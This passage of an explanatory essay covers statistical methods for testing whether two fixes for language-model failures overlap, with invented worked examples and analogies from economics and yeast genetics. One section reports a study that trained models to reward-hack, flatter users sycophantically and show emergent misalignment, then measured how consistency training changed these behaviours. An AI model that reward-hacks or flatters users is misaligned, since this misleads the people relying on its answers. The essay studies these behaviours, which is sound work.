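Now 25.75 is the average of the four cells, the coefficients on *a* and *b* are half the main effects, and the last coefficient is a quarter of the interaction. "The coefficient on A" in a paper could therefore be −20 or −6.25, depending on the coding.

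If the developer leaves out the product term, the best-fitting equation with 0/1 coding is 36.25 − 12.5*a* − 8.5*b*. It is off by 3.75 points in every cell.

| | Measured rate | Rate from the equation without the product |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fix | 40% | 36.25% |
| A alone | 20% | 23.75% |
| B alone | 24% | 27.75% |
| Both | 19% | 15.25% |

With the product term included, the model has four coefficients and fits the four rates exactly, so the error estimate has to come from repeated training runs, and the data given to the software must identify which run produced each answer. With four runs per cell and 500 prompts per run, the interaction has a standard error of 3.6 points under the earlier assumptions. Software that treated all the answers as independent would report about 1.9 points.

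The developer can use regression without assuming that effects follow a linear equation. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that in balanced experiments of this kind, regression leads to the same inferences as a calculation based only on the random assignment of treatments.

### Why a small share of variance can mean a large overlap

Papers often summarize a factorial experiment with an *analysis of variance*, which divides the differences between cells among the fixes and their interactions. For the invented model, the calculation starts by splitting each cell's distance from the average of 25.75 into three parts, using the coefficients from the effect-coded equation.

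| Cell | Distance from average | Part due to A | Part due to B | Part due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fix | +14.25 | +6.25 | +4.25 | +3.75 |
| A alone | −5.75 | −6.25 | +4.25 | −3.75 |
| B alone | −1.75 | +6.25 | −4.25 | −3.75 |
| Both | −6.75 | −6.25 | −4.25 | +3.75 |
| Sum of squares | 284.75 | 156.25 | 72.25 | 56.25 |
| Share | 100% | 55% | 25% | 20% |

B gains 16 points on its own but adds only one point to A's gain. A reader who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the fixes are mostly independent, with a modest overlap.

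The interaction's share of the variance is small for arithmetic reasons. Suppose two fixes each lower the failure rate from 40% to 20%, and neither makes the model fail a prompt it would otherwise pass. The next table shows the interaction's share at different degrees of overlap.

| Share of B's cures that A also achieves | Rate with both | Interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
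| None | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| A quarter | 5% | +5 | 1% |
| Half | 10% | +10 | 5% |
| Three quarters | 15% | +15 | 15% |
| All | 20% | +20 | 33% |

Even when the second fix is completely redundant, the interaction accounts for only a third of the variance. For example, if the rate is 40% with neither fix and 20% with either one or both, the two main effects and the halved interaction are each 10 points, so they get equal shares. Smaller overlaps account for almost none of the variance because the calculation squares them.

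The interaction's share of the variance shrinks further when one fix is much weaker than the other. If A lowers the rate from 40% to 20%, B lowers it from 40% to 36%, and both together lower it to 20%, B is again completely redundant beside A, but the interaction accounts for only about 1% of the variance. For the invented fixes, complete overlap would have left a rate of 20% instead of 19%, and the interaction would have accounted for 24% of the variance. The observed share of 20% is therefore close to what full redundancy would produce.

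Squaring also removes the sign, so the share of variance doesn't show whether two fixes overlap or reinforce each other. In the model with two sufficient defects, where the rates were 40, 38, 37 and 5, the interaction was −30 and accounted for 27% of the variance. That is a larger share than the shortfall accounted for in the invented example, even though these two fixes strongly reinforce each other.

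The shares also depend on which variance the analyst divides. The figures above are shares of the variance between cells. Many programs instead divide the variance between individual answers, and most of that variance comes from differences between prompts. On that basis, A accounts for about 2% of the variance, B for 0.9% and the interaction for 0.7%. These percentages are correct but almost useless for judging overlap.

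It is better to report the interaction with its confidence interval, and to give its ratio to the gain from the weaker fix. Here that ratio is 15/16, or 94%. The ratio still depends on the scale on which gains are assumed to add, but it reaches 100% when the weaker fix becomes redundant.

### Sharing the credit

Some developers want to divide the 21-point gain between the fixes, perhaps because two teams built them. In a cumulative test, each fix's share depends on which is added first. If A is first, it gets 20 points and B gets 1. If B is first, it gets 16 points and A gets 5.

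The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, averages over all possible orders:

A: (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points

B: (16 + 1) / 2 = 8.5 points

The shares add up to 21, and neither fix gets a larger share for being applied first. Each share is also that fix's main effect, because A's gain when applied first is its gain without B, and its gain when applied second is its gain with B.

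That makes the Shapley division useless for detecting an overlap. The method deducts half of the 15-point shortfall from each fix, and the result looks like two separate contributions. Very different models give the same division:

| Model | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes overlap | 40% | 20% | 24% | 19% | +15 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
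| Gains add | 40% | 27.5% | 31.5% | 19% | 0 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Fixes reinforce each other | 40% | 35% | 39% | 19% | −15 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

If a paper reports only the Shapley shares, readers can't tell a nearly redundant fix from one that works only when combined with others.

With three or more fixes, the Shapley shares still sum to the combined gain, but the main effects may not. The shares and main effects are equal if the fixes interact only in pairs. In Chong's experiment with four retrieval features, the main effects sum to 0.68 points but the combined gain was 0.75, a difference due to interactions among three or four features (or noise in estimating them). Calculating the Shapley shares for four fixes requires all 16 cells, which are also enough to calculate the interactions directly.

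### Gelbach's decomposition

Economists have worked for decades on a problem that looks similar. The py-econometrics statistical software guide *How much do Covariates Matter?* introduces it with the gender wage gap. Men and women differ in education, experience and industry, and a researcher may want to know how much of the gap each difference explains. A common approach is to add these variables to a regression one at a time and see how much the gap shrinks each time.

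Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, warned that the answer depends on the order in which the researcher adds the variables, if they are correlated with each other. His alternative uses a standard formula for the bias that comes from leaving variables out. Suppose a regression with no other variables finds a gap of *G*, and one with two added variables finds a gap of *H*. Then

*G* − *H* = *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂

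where *d*₁ is the difference between the groups in the first variable and *g*₁ is that variable's coefficient in the full regression, and likewise for the second variable. Each product is one variable's contribution. All the coefficients come from the same full regression, so there is no order to choose.

Suppose the failure rate of one developer's released models is 10 points lower than that of a rival's. The developer's models are also two doublings larger on average, and have had two more rounds of safety training. In the full regression, each doubling in size is associated with a failure rate 1 point lower, and each round of safety training with a rate 2 points lower. Size then accounts for 2 points of the gap and safety training for 4, leaving 4 points unexplained.

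Within each company, larger models also tend to get more safety training. If each extra doubling in model size goes with another half round of safety training, and each extra round goes with another half doubling in size, adding the variables one at a time gives quite different answers.

| Method | Size | Safety training | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add size first | 4 points | 2 points | 4 points |
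| Add safety training first | 1 point | 5 points | 4 points |
| Gelbach's decomposition | 2 points | 4 points | 4 points |

Gelbach's decomposition shows no overlap between the two invented fixes, although their overlap is nearly complete. Suppose A takes the place of the company and B is the added variable. In a balanced experiment, half the models with A also have B, and so do half the models without A. The difference *d* is therefore zero, which makes B's contribution zero whatever its coefficient. The coefficient on A is −12.5 whether or not the regression includes B.

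The order in which variables are added to a wage regression matters only because the variables are correlated. In a cumulative ablation of the invented fixes, order matters even though the fixes are uncorrelated across the four cells, because each fix changes what the other achieves.

Under 0/1 coding, adding the product *ab* moves the coefficient on A from −12.5 to −20. Under effect coding, the coefficient stays at −6.25. The 7.5-point shift under 0/1 coding occurs because adding *ab* changes what the coefficient means, so the shift does not measure overlap.

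### Variance that two variables explain in common

*Commonality analysis* seems even better suited to the problem, because one of its outputs has the name "common variance". It divides the variance that a regression explains into a part unique to each variable and a part that either could explain. If *R*² is the share of variance a regression explains, the common part is

*R*²(A) + *R*²(B) − *R*²(A and B)

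For the four invented cells, A alone explains 54.9% of the variance, B alone explains 25.4%, and a regression with both but no product term explains 80.2%. The common part is zero, apart from rounding. It is always zero in a balanced experiment, because A and B are uncorrelated and so explain separate parts of the variance. The overlap is in the 19.8% that the regression without the product term leaves unexplained.

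The opposite error occurs when developers choose the fixes. Suppose that of 100 released models, 40 have neither fix, 40 have both, 10 have only A and 10 have only B. The next table shows how the gains are divided between A and B when the fixes overlap, as in the invented example, and when their gains add, leaving 4% when both are applied.

| Fixes and data | Unique to A | Unique to B | Common | Interaction |
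|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping, balanced experiment | 54.9% | 25.4% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Additive, balanced experiment | 61.0% | 39.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overlapping, 100 released models | 25.5% | 11.8% | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| Additive, 100 released models | 24.6% | 15.8% | 59.6% | 0% |

Among the released models, the common part is larger for the additive fixes than for the overlapping ones. It is large in both cases because developers tend to use A and B together, which makes it hard to tell which fix caused which effect. Only the last column distinguishes additive fixes from overlapping ones.

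### The interaction term in an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

The *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* splits the difference in outcomes between two groups into three parts. One arises because their circumstances differ, one because the same circumstances affect them differently, and one from both together, which economists call an interaction.

For example, suppose half of model P's users state an opinion in their prompts, and 30% of model Q's users do. Model P fails on 40% of those prompts and model Q on 20%, while both fail on 10% of other prompts. The overall failure rates are 25% and 13%, a gap of 12 points. With model Q as the baseline:

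- **Circumstances:** P gets 20 percentage points more prompts with opinions, and an opinion raises Q's failure rate by 10 points. This contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.
- **Coefficients:** an opinion raises P's failure rate by 20 points more than Q's, and 30% of Q's prompts contain one. This contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.
- **Interaction:** P gets more of these prompts and also handles each one worse. This contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

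With model P as the baseline, the three contributions are 6, 10 and −4. For the invented fixes, too, the sign of the interaction term depends on the baseline. If we start with no fixes and add each one, the 21-point gain is 20 + 16 − 15. If we start with both and remove each one, it is 5 + 1 + 15. An analyst who reports only the sign of the interaction term can therefore make the same data look like an overlap or a reinforcement.

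This interaction is a difference between differences, but it concerns a group's circumstances and its sensitivity to them. In the invented experiment, the method would compare models with A to models without A, and treat B as a circumstance. Half of each group has B, so the difference in circumstances is zero and the interaction term is 0 × 15 = 0. The 15 is the difference between the groups' coefficients, because B lowers the failure rate by 16 points in one group and by 1 point in the other. A summary that combines the coefficients into one figure would hide this difference.

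*Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) recasts the method in causal terms, drops the assumption of a linear equation, and adds a component for selection. Two groups can receive a treatment equally often but benefit from it by different amounts, because in one group the treatment goes to the members it helps most. The same could happen if one developer applied fix B only to the models it suited, while another applied it to every model.

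### Where these decompositions help

All these methods are useful for comparing released models, where outsiders can't choose which fixes each model gets and companies often change size, training data and safety training at once. Gelbach's decomposition can break down a gap between models in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which variables are added. A large common part in a commonality analysis indicates that the data can't separate two changes. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer applied one change without the other.

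The methods can also help within an experiment if the developer measures something that the fixes might act through. Suppose a separate test scores each trained model's preference for agreeing with users. On average, A lowers this score by 10 points and B lowers it by 7. In a regression of the failure rate on the score and both fixes, each additional point of the score is associated with a failure rate 1.1 points higher. The score accounts for 11 of the 12.5 points in A's main effect and 7.7 of the 8.5 points in B's. This would be a good reason to suspect that both fixes work mainly by weakening the same preference, and the failure rates alone could not provide this evidence.

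The 1.1 is the weak point because the developer assigned the fixes but not the score, so something else that varies between training runs may affect both the score and the failures. For instance, some runs might produce models with better factual knowledge, which might agree less often and fail less often. Changing the score directly would be a better test, and measurements inside the model sometimes make that possible. The developer also needs repeated runs, because four cells are too few to estimate an extra coefficient alongside the effects of both fixes and their interaction.

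### Published trials without interaction terms

Economists also run factorial experiments, and many leave the interactions out of the analysis. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the *short* model, which omits the interactions. When the three researchers re-analysed the data with the *long* model, which includes the interactions, more than half of the published results lost statistical significance.

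The short model is attractive because it is more precise. It estimates A's main effect with a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. The long model estimates A's effect when B is absent, which uses only half the results, so the standard error is 2.8*σ*/√*N*, about 41% larger.

Some of the lost significance comes from this difference alone. Even if there were no interaction, an effect 2.5 standard errors from zero in the short model would be about 1.8 from zero in the long model, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The re-analysis therefore shows that many of the conclusions relied on assuming that interactions were zero, not that half of the published effects were false.

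When that assumption is wrong, the short model can mislead a developer who plans to use one fix alone. Suppose the failure rates were 40% with neither fix, 40% with A, 24% with B and 14% with both. Fix A does nothing alone and lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points when B is also applied, so its estimated effect in the short model is 5 points. With enough data that estimate will be statistically significant, but a developer who applies A without B will get no improvement. The 5-point figure is still a legitimate estimate if it is reported as an average of A's effects with and without B.

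A common compromise is to test the interaction first and drop it if it is not significant. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that this also leads to incorrect inference, because the later tests ignore that the same data were used to choose the model. In a small experiment, the first test can easily miss a real interaction. With one training run per cell and 500 prompts per run, the interaction in the invented example had a standard error of 7.1 points, so the test would miss a true interaction of 15 points about 44% of the time. The developer would then report a regression that assumes the two gains add.

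For someone looking for a shared cause, the interaction is the main result, and its confidence interval belongs in the paper even if it includes zero. An interval from −2 to +28 points would be consistent with both independence and near-complete overlap.

### Complementary practices in firms

Economists who study management ask almost the same question as the developer, but about business practices. Two practices are *complements* if adopting one raises the return to the other, and *substitutes* if adopting one lowers it. If we use success rates instead of profits, the invented fixes are substitutes, because 81 − 80 − 76 + 60 = −15.

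There are two usual tests. The *adoption* test checks whether firms that use one practice also tend to use the other, after allowing for observable differences between firms. The *production function* test compares how well firms with different combinations of practices perform. *Technological and Organizational Capital*, by Stucki and Wochner, calls this second test the performance differences approach and credits it to Erik Brynjolfsson and Paul Milgrom, who wrote the handbook chapter *Complementarity in Organizations* (2012).

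Joint adoption is weak evidence that two practices are complements. They may appear together because the same consultant recommends both, and managers may not know which combinations work. For the same reasons, most companies' use of two safety fixes would be weak evidence that the fixes are complements.

Comparing performance is more direct, but *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices* (Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos, 2007) gives two conditions for trusting it. Enough firms must use combinations of practices that are not the best for them, or there will be little to compare. The analysis must also not omit any important variable that both improves performance and makes firms more likely to adopt several practices.

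They also show that more than two practices require a stricter test. With a third practice, A and B are complements only if the interaction between them is at least zero both with and without the third, and positive in at least one of those cases. With *n* practices there are 2ⁿ⁻² such conditions. For substitutes, the signs reverse. A single average interaction can hide a failure of these conditions. In Chong's experiment, the shortfall of 0.46 points between the completeness check and agentic search appeared with the other two features off. Across the three settings with one or both of those features on, it averaged only about 0.03.

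Lokshin and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with three practices and 1,000 firms. It identified the true relationship 94% of the time when the practices explained about 90% of the variation in performance, 83% when they explained half, and 63% when they explained a tenth. The method was often wrong when outcomes were noisy, even though it was the right test and the data had no selection problem.

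The selection problem is harder to solve. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) models firms that choose practices partly for reasons an outside researcher cannot see, such as how well each practice suits them. These hidden reasons bias several standard tests, in a direction that depends on whether the practices are complements and on how their hidden returns are correlated. Different tests can share the same bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

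Selection alone could produce the invented table. Suppose the gains from A and B add perfectly, at 20 and 16 points. Developers apply one fix or none to ordinary models, which would fail 40% of the time without either fix. They apply both only to difficult models, which would fail 55% of the time without either, and this lowers their failure rate to 19%. A researcher comparing released models would find failure rates of 40% with no fix, 20% with A, 24% with B and 19% with both, and would calculate an interaction of +15 points between two fixes that do not overlap at all. If only the developers with the cleanest training data used both fixes, the bias would be in the opposite direction and could hide a real overlap.

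Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, explains that firms adopt practices in clusters and that Athey and Stern address this with a separate outside influence on each practice. Each influence, which economists call an *instrument*, must change whether a firm adopts the practice without being related to how well the practice would work there. *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity between Decentralization and Performance Pay* uses differences in how steeply Canadian regions tax higher incomes. Steeper taxes make performance pay less attractive to employees, so firms have a reason to avoid it that has little to do with how they are organized. The study found that performance pay and decentralized decisions are complements.

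Stucki and Wochner used surveys of Swiss firms from 2002, 2005, 2008 and 2011. They compared each firm with itself over time, which removed the influence of any hidden difference that stayed constant. Giving employees more say raised productivity when firms combined it with information technology, but lowered productivity when they combined it with communication technology. Treating both technologies as a single "ICT" variable made the interactions look weak, because the opposite effects partly cancelled. An analyst who grouped several safety fixes under one label could miss an overlap in the same way.

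A developer who assigns the fixes in an experiment needs no instrument, because which fixes a model gets is then unrelated to how hard it is to correct. A researcher who can study only released models would need one, such as a licensing dispute that stopped some companies from using a particular set of safety training data. That dispute would serve as an instrument for only one fix, so the researcher would need another for the second.

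## Comparing which failures each fix removes

A 20% failure rate after fix A shows how many prompts still fail, but not which ones. The developer usually already has the result for each prompt, because the test scores them separately. The developer can use these results to distinguish between explanations that predict the same four failure rates.

### Counting the shared cures

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the unmodified model fails 400 of them. Applied alone, fix A removes 200 of those failures and fix B removes 160. The number of failures that both fixes remove depends on how the fixes relate to the causes of the failures.

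| Of the 400 failing prompts | Separate causes | Random shares | Nested cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured by A and by B | 0 | 80 | 160 |
| Cured only by A | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Cured only by B | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Cured by neither | 40 | 120 | 200 |

If each fix removed a random share of the failures, A would fix about 80 of the 160 prompts that B fixes, and chance would usually move that count by no more than 10. A count of 150 would be far outside that range.

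This test does not need a model with both fixes, but such a model provides a check. If that model fails on 19% of prompts, the two fixes together cure 210. Fix A alone cures 200 prompts and fix B alone cures 160, so if the pair cures exactly the prompts that either fix cures alone, the two fixes must share 200 + 160 − 210 = 150 prompts. If the developer counts only 80 shared prompts, the model with both fixes should have failed on 12%, and the extra failures could come from interference between the fixes.

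The count can also reveal a shared defect when the interaction does not. In the earlier example of a single defect with two partial repairs, the gains added exactly, yet the count would be 160. But the count would also be 160 if there were two different defects and the failure required both.

Researchers often summarize this kind of overlap with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

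κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out in a comparison of vision models with people, raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy. Here, A and B agree on a prompt if both cure it or neither does. They would be expected to agree on 50% of the 400 prompts by chance. With 150 shared cures, they agree on 85%, so κ is 0.7.

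Even if A cured every prompt that B cured, κ would be only 0.8, because A cures more prompts than B. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that κ can never be high for two classifiers whose accuracies differ substantially. If B cured only 40 prompts, and A cured all of them too, κ would be 0.2, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the fixes had little in common. Reporting the number of shared cures alongside its chance value and its maximum is clearer. Here the fixes share 150 cures, compared with 80 expected by chance and a maximum of 160.

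### When some prompts are easy to cure

Unrelated fixes can remove many of the same failures because those failures are easy to remove. Suppose half of the 400 failures are easy to remove and half are hard, and that fixes A and B work independently within each group.

| | Prompts | A cures | B cures | Expected shared cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 160 | 130 | 104 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 30 | 6 |
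| Total | 400 | 200 | 160 | 110 |

The expected overlap is 110 instead of 80, even though the fixes have nothing in common. Comparing the observed count with the chance value within each group removes the extra 30.

The measure of difficulty should not come from A or B. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) scores each question's difficulty for one model by the share of the other models that answer it correctly. The study has four models, so the score has only four possible values. Questions with the same score can still differ in difficulty, so some of the inflation will remain.

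With results from many models, the developer can use *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing. In the version that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes, the probability that model *m* passes prompt *i* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ)))

where *θ*ₘ is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the prompt's difficulty, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. Multiplying the two fixed models' probabilities for each prompt and adding up the products gives the overlap that difficulty alone would produce.

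The effect of this adjustment varies a lot between data sets. It removed most of the association between failures for the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of models had deviation scores on 62 questions with an average correlation of 0.90, and controlling for each question's average score lowered the correlation only to 0.84.

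Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real shared cause. In the single-defect example, the easy prompts are the ones that fail only when the defect is strong. Among prompts of equal difficulty, A and B would show no excess overlap, even though they repair the same defect.

A third fix helps show how much of the overlap between A and B comes from ordinary difficulty. Suppose fix C, which teaches the model facts, also cures 160 prompts. If A and B share 150 cures while A and C share 110, ordinary difficulty could explain 110 of the cures A and B share, but the other 40 are particular to A and B.

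Faulty prompts also inflate the overlap. If 187 of the 400 failures were prompts that no model could pass, all the cures would be among the other 213, and 150 shared cures would be expected by chance. The developer can check for this by reading the prompts that fail under every fix.

### When answers vary by chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can pass a prompt once and fail it on the next attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of test questions. Testing more prompts gives a more precise count of the failures that more than one fix removes, but it does not correct the bias from prediction noise.

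Suppose A really cures 200 prompts and B cures 150 of those. A cured prompt passes 90% of the time, and an uncured one 10%. With one answer per prompt, A will appear to cure 200 and B 160, as before, but only about 128 prompts will pass under both.

In an extreme case, two fixes can act on all the same prompts and still share no more cures than chance predicts. Suppose A gives each of the 400 failing prompts a 50% chance of passing, and B gives each a 40% chance. With one answer per prompt, the fixes would share about 80 cures, the number expected by chance. Ten answers per prompt would show that A acts on all the prompts. Most would pass about five times under A, whereas a fix that fully cured half the prompts would produce many scores of ten and many of zero.

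Marking answers only as right or wrong also weakens correlations. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) simulated questions with hidden scores that determined whether the model passed. The correlation between pass/fail results was about half that between the hidden scores.

Noise can also raise the count. Suppose 40 of the 400 original failures were bad luck, and the unmodified model would pass those prompts on almost any other attempt. Both fixes will seem to cure nearly all 40. Even if the remaining cures overlap only by chance, the expected count rises from 80 to about 93. The developer can run the unmodified model again to find out how many prompts recover without any fix.

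The grader also adds uncertainty about which prompts failed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether models' written reasoning was faithful. The classifiers differed in both how many cases they flagged and which ones. For prompts with sycophantic hints, their agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.06). Random grading errors make it harder to see that two fixes remove the same failures, and a grader that always misjudges the same prompts can make it look as if they do when they don't.

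### Errors that different models share

Researchers have used similar tests to check whether different models fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues corrected for accuracy by looking only at questions that both models answered wrongly. Besides the 71 models described earlier, they studied 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options. Random wrong answers would have matched 12.7% of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company added 6.6.

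Two of the 71 models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, stood out because they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Question difficulty is very unlikely to produce such close agreement, so it is reasonable to guess that the two models have a common origin.

For most pairs, the choice of baseline matters more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that models favour certain answer positions, so two models can pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time without sharing any misconception. The paper accounts for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions and measuring how often they match. However, the study had little statistical power because the models had only 46 questions in common, and one comparison used just 12 questions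 that both models got wrong.

The kind of mistake can hint at a cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges classified 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those 51 items, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the whole set. A shared bias towards that label is a more specific explanation than difficulty, and an experimenter could test it.

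Averaging repeated answers removes random noise but not the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked models for rough numerical estimates. Once it subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in repeated answers were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Similar training text and features of the questions remain possible explanations.

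*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined what predicts shared failures. Agreement between two models' failures (κ) fell from 0.167 to 0.086 as the inferred difference between their generating processes increased, and a similar decline remained after adjusting for capability. The difference in meaning between their outputs did not predict shared failures. Two fixes that look different may likewise leave the same failures.

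### Consistency training and four kinds of failure

Evaluators can also compare fixes across several kinds of failure. An *effect profile* lists how much a fix changes each kind. If fixes A and B both reduce agreement with false claims, reduce flattery and increase refusals, a common mechanism is more plausible than if they both reduce the same failure and change nothing else.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, provide such profiles for seven methods of *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, generally using its own answers as the training material. They first trained separate models to show one of four failures:

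- **Reward hacking:** exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.
- **Emergent misalignment:** induced here with material such as risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlations:** relying on accidental clues, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

Two of the methods use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a cue that encourages the failure. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to have the same internal activations.

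| Failure | Runs that reduced it, all seven methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

A developer who measured only reward hacking would have recommended both ACT and BCT without learning that they tend to make sycophancy worse. Their effects across failures are similar enough to suggest that they work in related ways, as we would expect from their design. They differ on spurious correlations, but with 20 runs per method, neither result was significantly different from an even split between improvement and harm.

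As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own answers without selecting, scoring or refining them. Like the consistency methods, this tended to reduce reward hacking (by 7.1 points on average) and emergent misalignment (by 0.8), but sycophancy changed by only −0.7 points. Two of the consistency methods raised sycophancy by 4.2 and 7.8 points. Training on a model's own answers may therefore explain much of the improvement, while selecting or refining those answers may make sycophancy worse. The evidence for the effect on sycophancy is weaker, since the paper reports a significant difference from the control for only one method.

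Africa and Mani induced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in separate models with separate training data, so the two failures had different causes even though the same methods reduce both. Both failures may be unstable, however, and Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. Reward hacking took many forms, whereas sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

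The profile also depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work had reduced sycophancy with ACT and BCT, in models that usually weren't sycophantic on clean prompts. Two fixes that do the same thing could therefore have different profiles if they were tested on different starting models.

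### Interactions with a panel of other fixes

An *interaction profile* lists how a fix interacts with each of a panel of other fixes. Suppose the developer tests A, B and C with five others, called P to T, and measures these interactions in percentage points:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | +12 | +1 | −6 | +8 | 0 |
| Fix B | +9 | +3 | −4 | +5 | +1 |
| Fix C | +1 | +9 | +2 | −4 | +7 |

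The profiles of A and B correlate at 0.98, while those of A and C correlate at −0.47. If the order of the interactions were random, A and B would rank all five the same way only once in 120 times. A single interaction is weaker evidence, because a floor, unequal tuning or a curved scale can easily produce one shortfall. A curved scale can also make profiles similar, since every strong fix will then overlap most with the other strong fixes. C's different profile is evidence against that explanation if C is about as strong as A and B, because a curve should then have given it the same pattern.

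Matching profiles suggest that A and B act on the same causal chain, but the fixes may act on different links. The experiment is also resource-intensive because the table requires 24 cells: one with no fix, eight with a single fix and 15 with a pair.

Reusing those cells can create a false correlation between the profiles of A and B. The result for P alone is used to calculate both A's interaction with P and B's interaction with P, so an error in it shifts both in the same direction. Even if there were no real interactions, the expected correlation would be about 0.5 if every cell were equally noisy. The developer can avoid this by using separate training runs of P alone for the two calculations.

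### How well the inference works in yeast

Yeast geneticists have measured such profiles for thousands of genes and can compare their inferences with known biology. They call an interaction *positive* when a double mutant grows better than the product rule predicts, and *negative* when it grows worse. A positive interaction corresponds to a shortfall between two fixes, because the second deletion does less damage than expected.

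Bandyopadhyay, Kelley and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Maps of Protein Complexes from Quantitative Genetic Interaction Data*, checked which of 182,669 gene pairs make proteins that belong to the same known complex, a group of proteins that work together physically. Pairs with extreme interaction scores were about 100 times as likely to share a complex as random pairs. Pairs with strong evidence that their proteins bind to each other were about 50 times as likely.

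A 100-fold increase does not make it safe to infer that a particular pair shares a complex. If one random pair in 500 shared a complex, one extreme pair in five would. The increase appeared among both the most positive and the most negative interactions, so negative interactions could indicate a shared complex too. Among known complexes with mostly negative interactions, 80% contained a gene that yeast cannot live without, compared with 20% of those with mostly positive interactions.

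Later studies tested whether two genes that interact positively also work together, which is the reverse question and closer to the developer's. They found that such genes usually do not. Bellay, Atluri and colleagues (2011), in *Putting genetic interactions in context through a global modular decomposition*, searched data on about 5.4 million double mutants for blocks, in which every gene in one group interacts with every gene in another. Of the 572 positive blocks they could classify, 104 (18%) had groups that overlapped substantially, as expected if the interactions lay within a pathway. The other 82% linked separate groups.

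*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result from some 23 million double mutants. Between 75% and 78% of positive interactions connected distantly related genes, whose products seemed to work in different compartments of the cell. The review *Prediction of Genetic Interactions Using Machine Learning and Network Properties* (Madhukar, Elemento and Pandey, 2015) also describes positive interactions as harder to interpret than negative ones.

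These percentages depend partly on where researchers draw the boundaries between pathways. *Genetic interaction networks* points out that many of the modules in earlier studies were very small, so some interactions "between pathways" may lie within one larger pathway. A developer similarly has to decide whether "prefers agreeing" and "avoids conflict" are one defect or two.

General effects on the cell explain many of the distant interactions. Some mutations slow cell division, giving the cell time to correct problems caused by another mutation. Costanzo and colleagues attributed 30% of the positive interactions among essential genes to roles in the cell cycle, and another 16% to the systems that maintain and recycle proteins. Similarly, a fix that made a language model refuse many requests could leave fewer bad answers for any other fix to prevent. It would then produce shortfalls when combined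 with fixes unrelated to refusal.

Patterns of interactions have been more reliable than single interactions. Bellay and colleagues estimated that 17.6% of negative interactions inside blocks were false, compared with 54% of isolated ones. Costanzo and colleagues found that genes whose interaction profiles correlated above 0.4 tended to belong to the same pathway or complex. Correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 pointed to a broader biological process, and weaker ones only to the same part of the cell. Among essential genes, however, a single negative interaction predicted a shared complex as well as a similar profile did.

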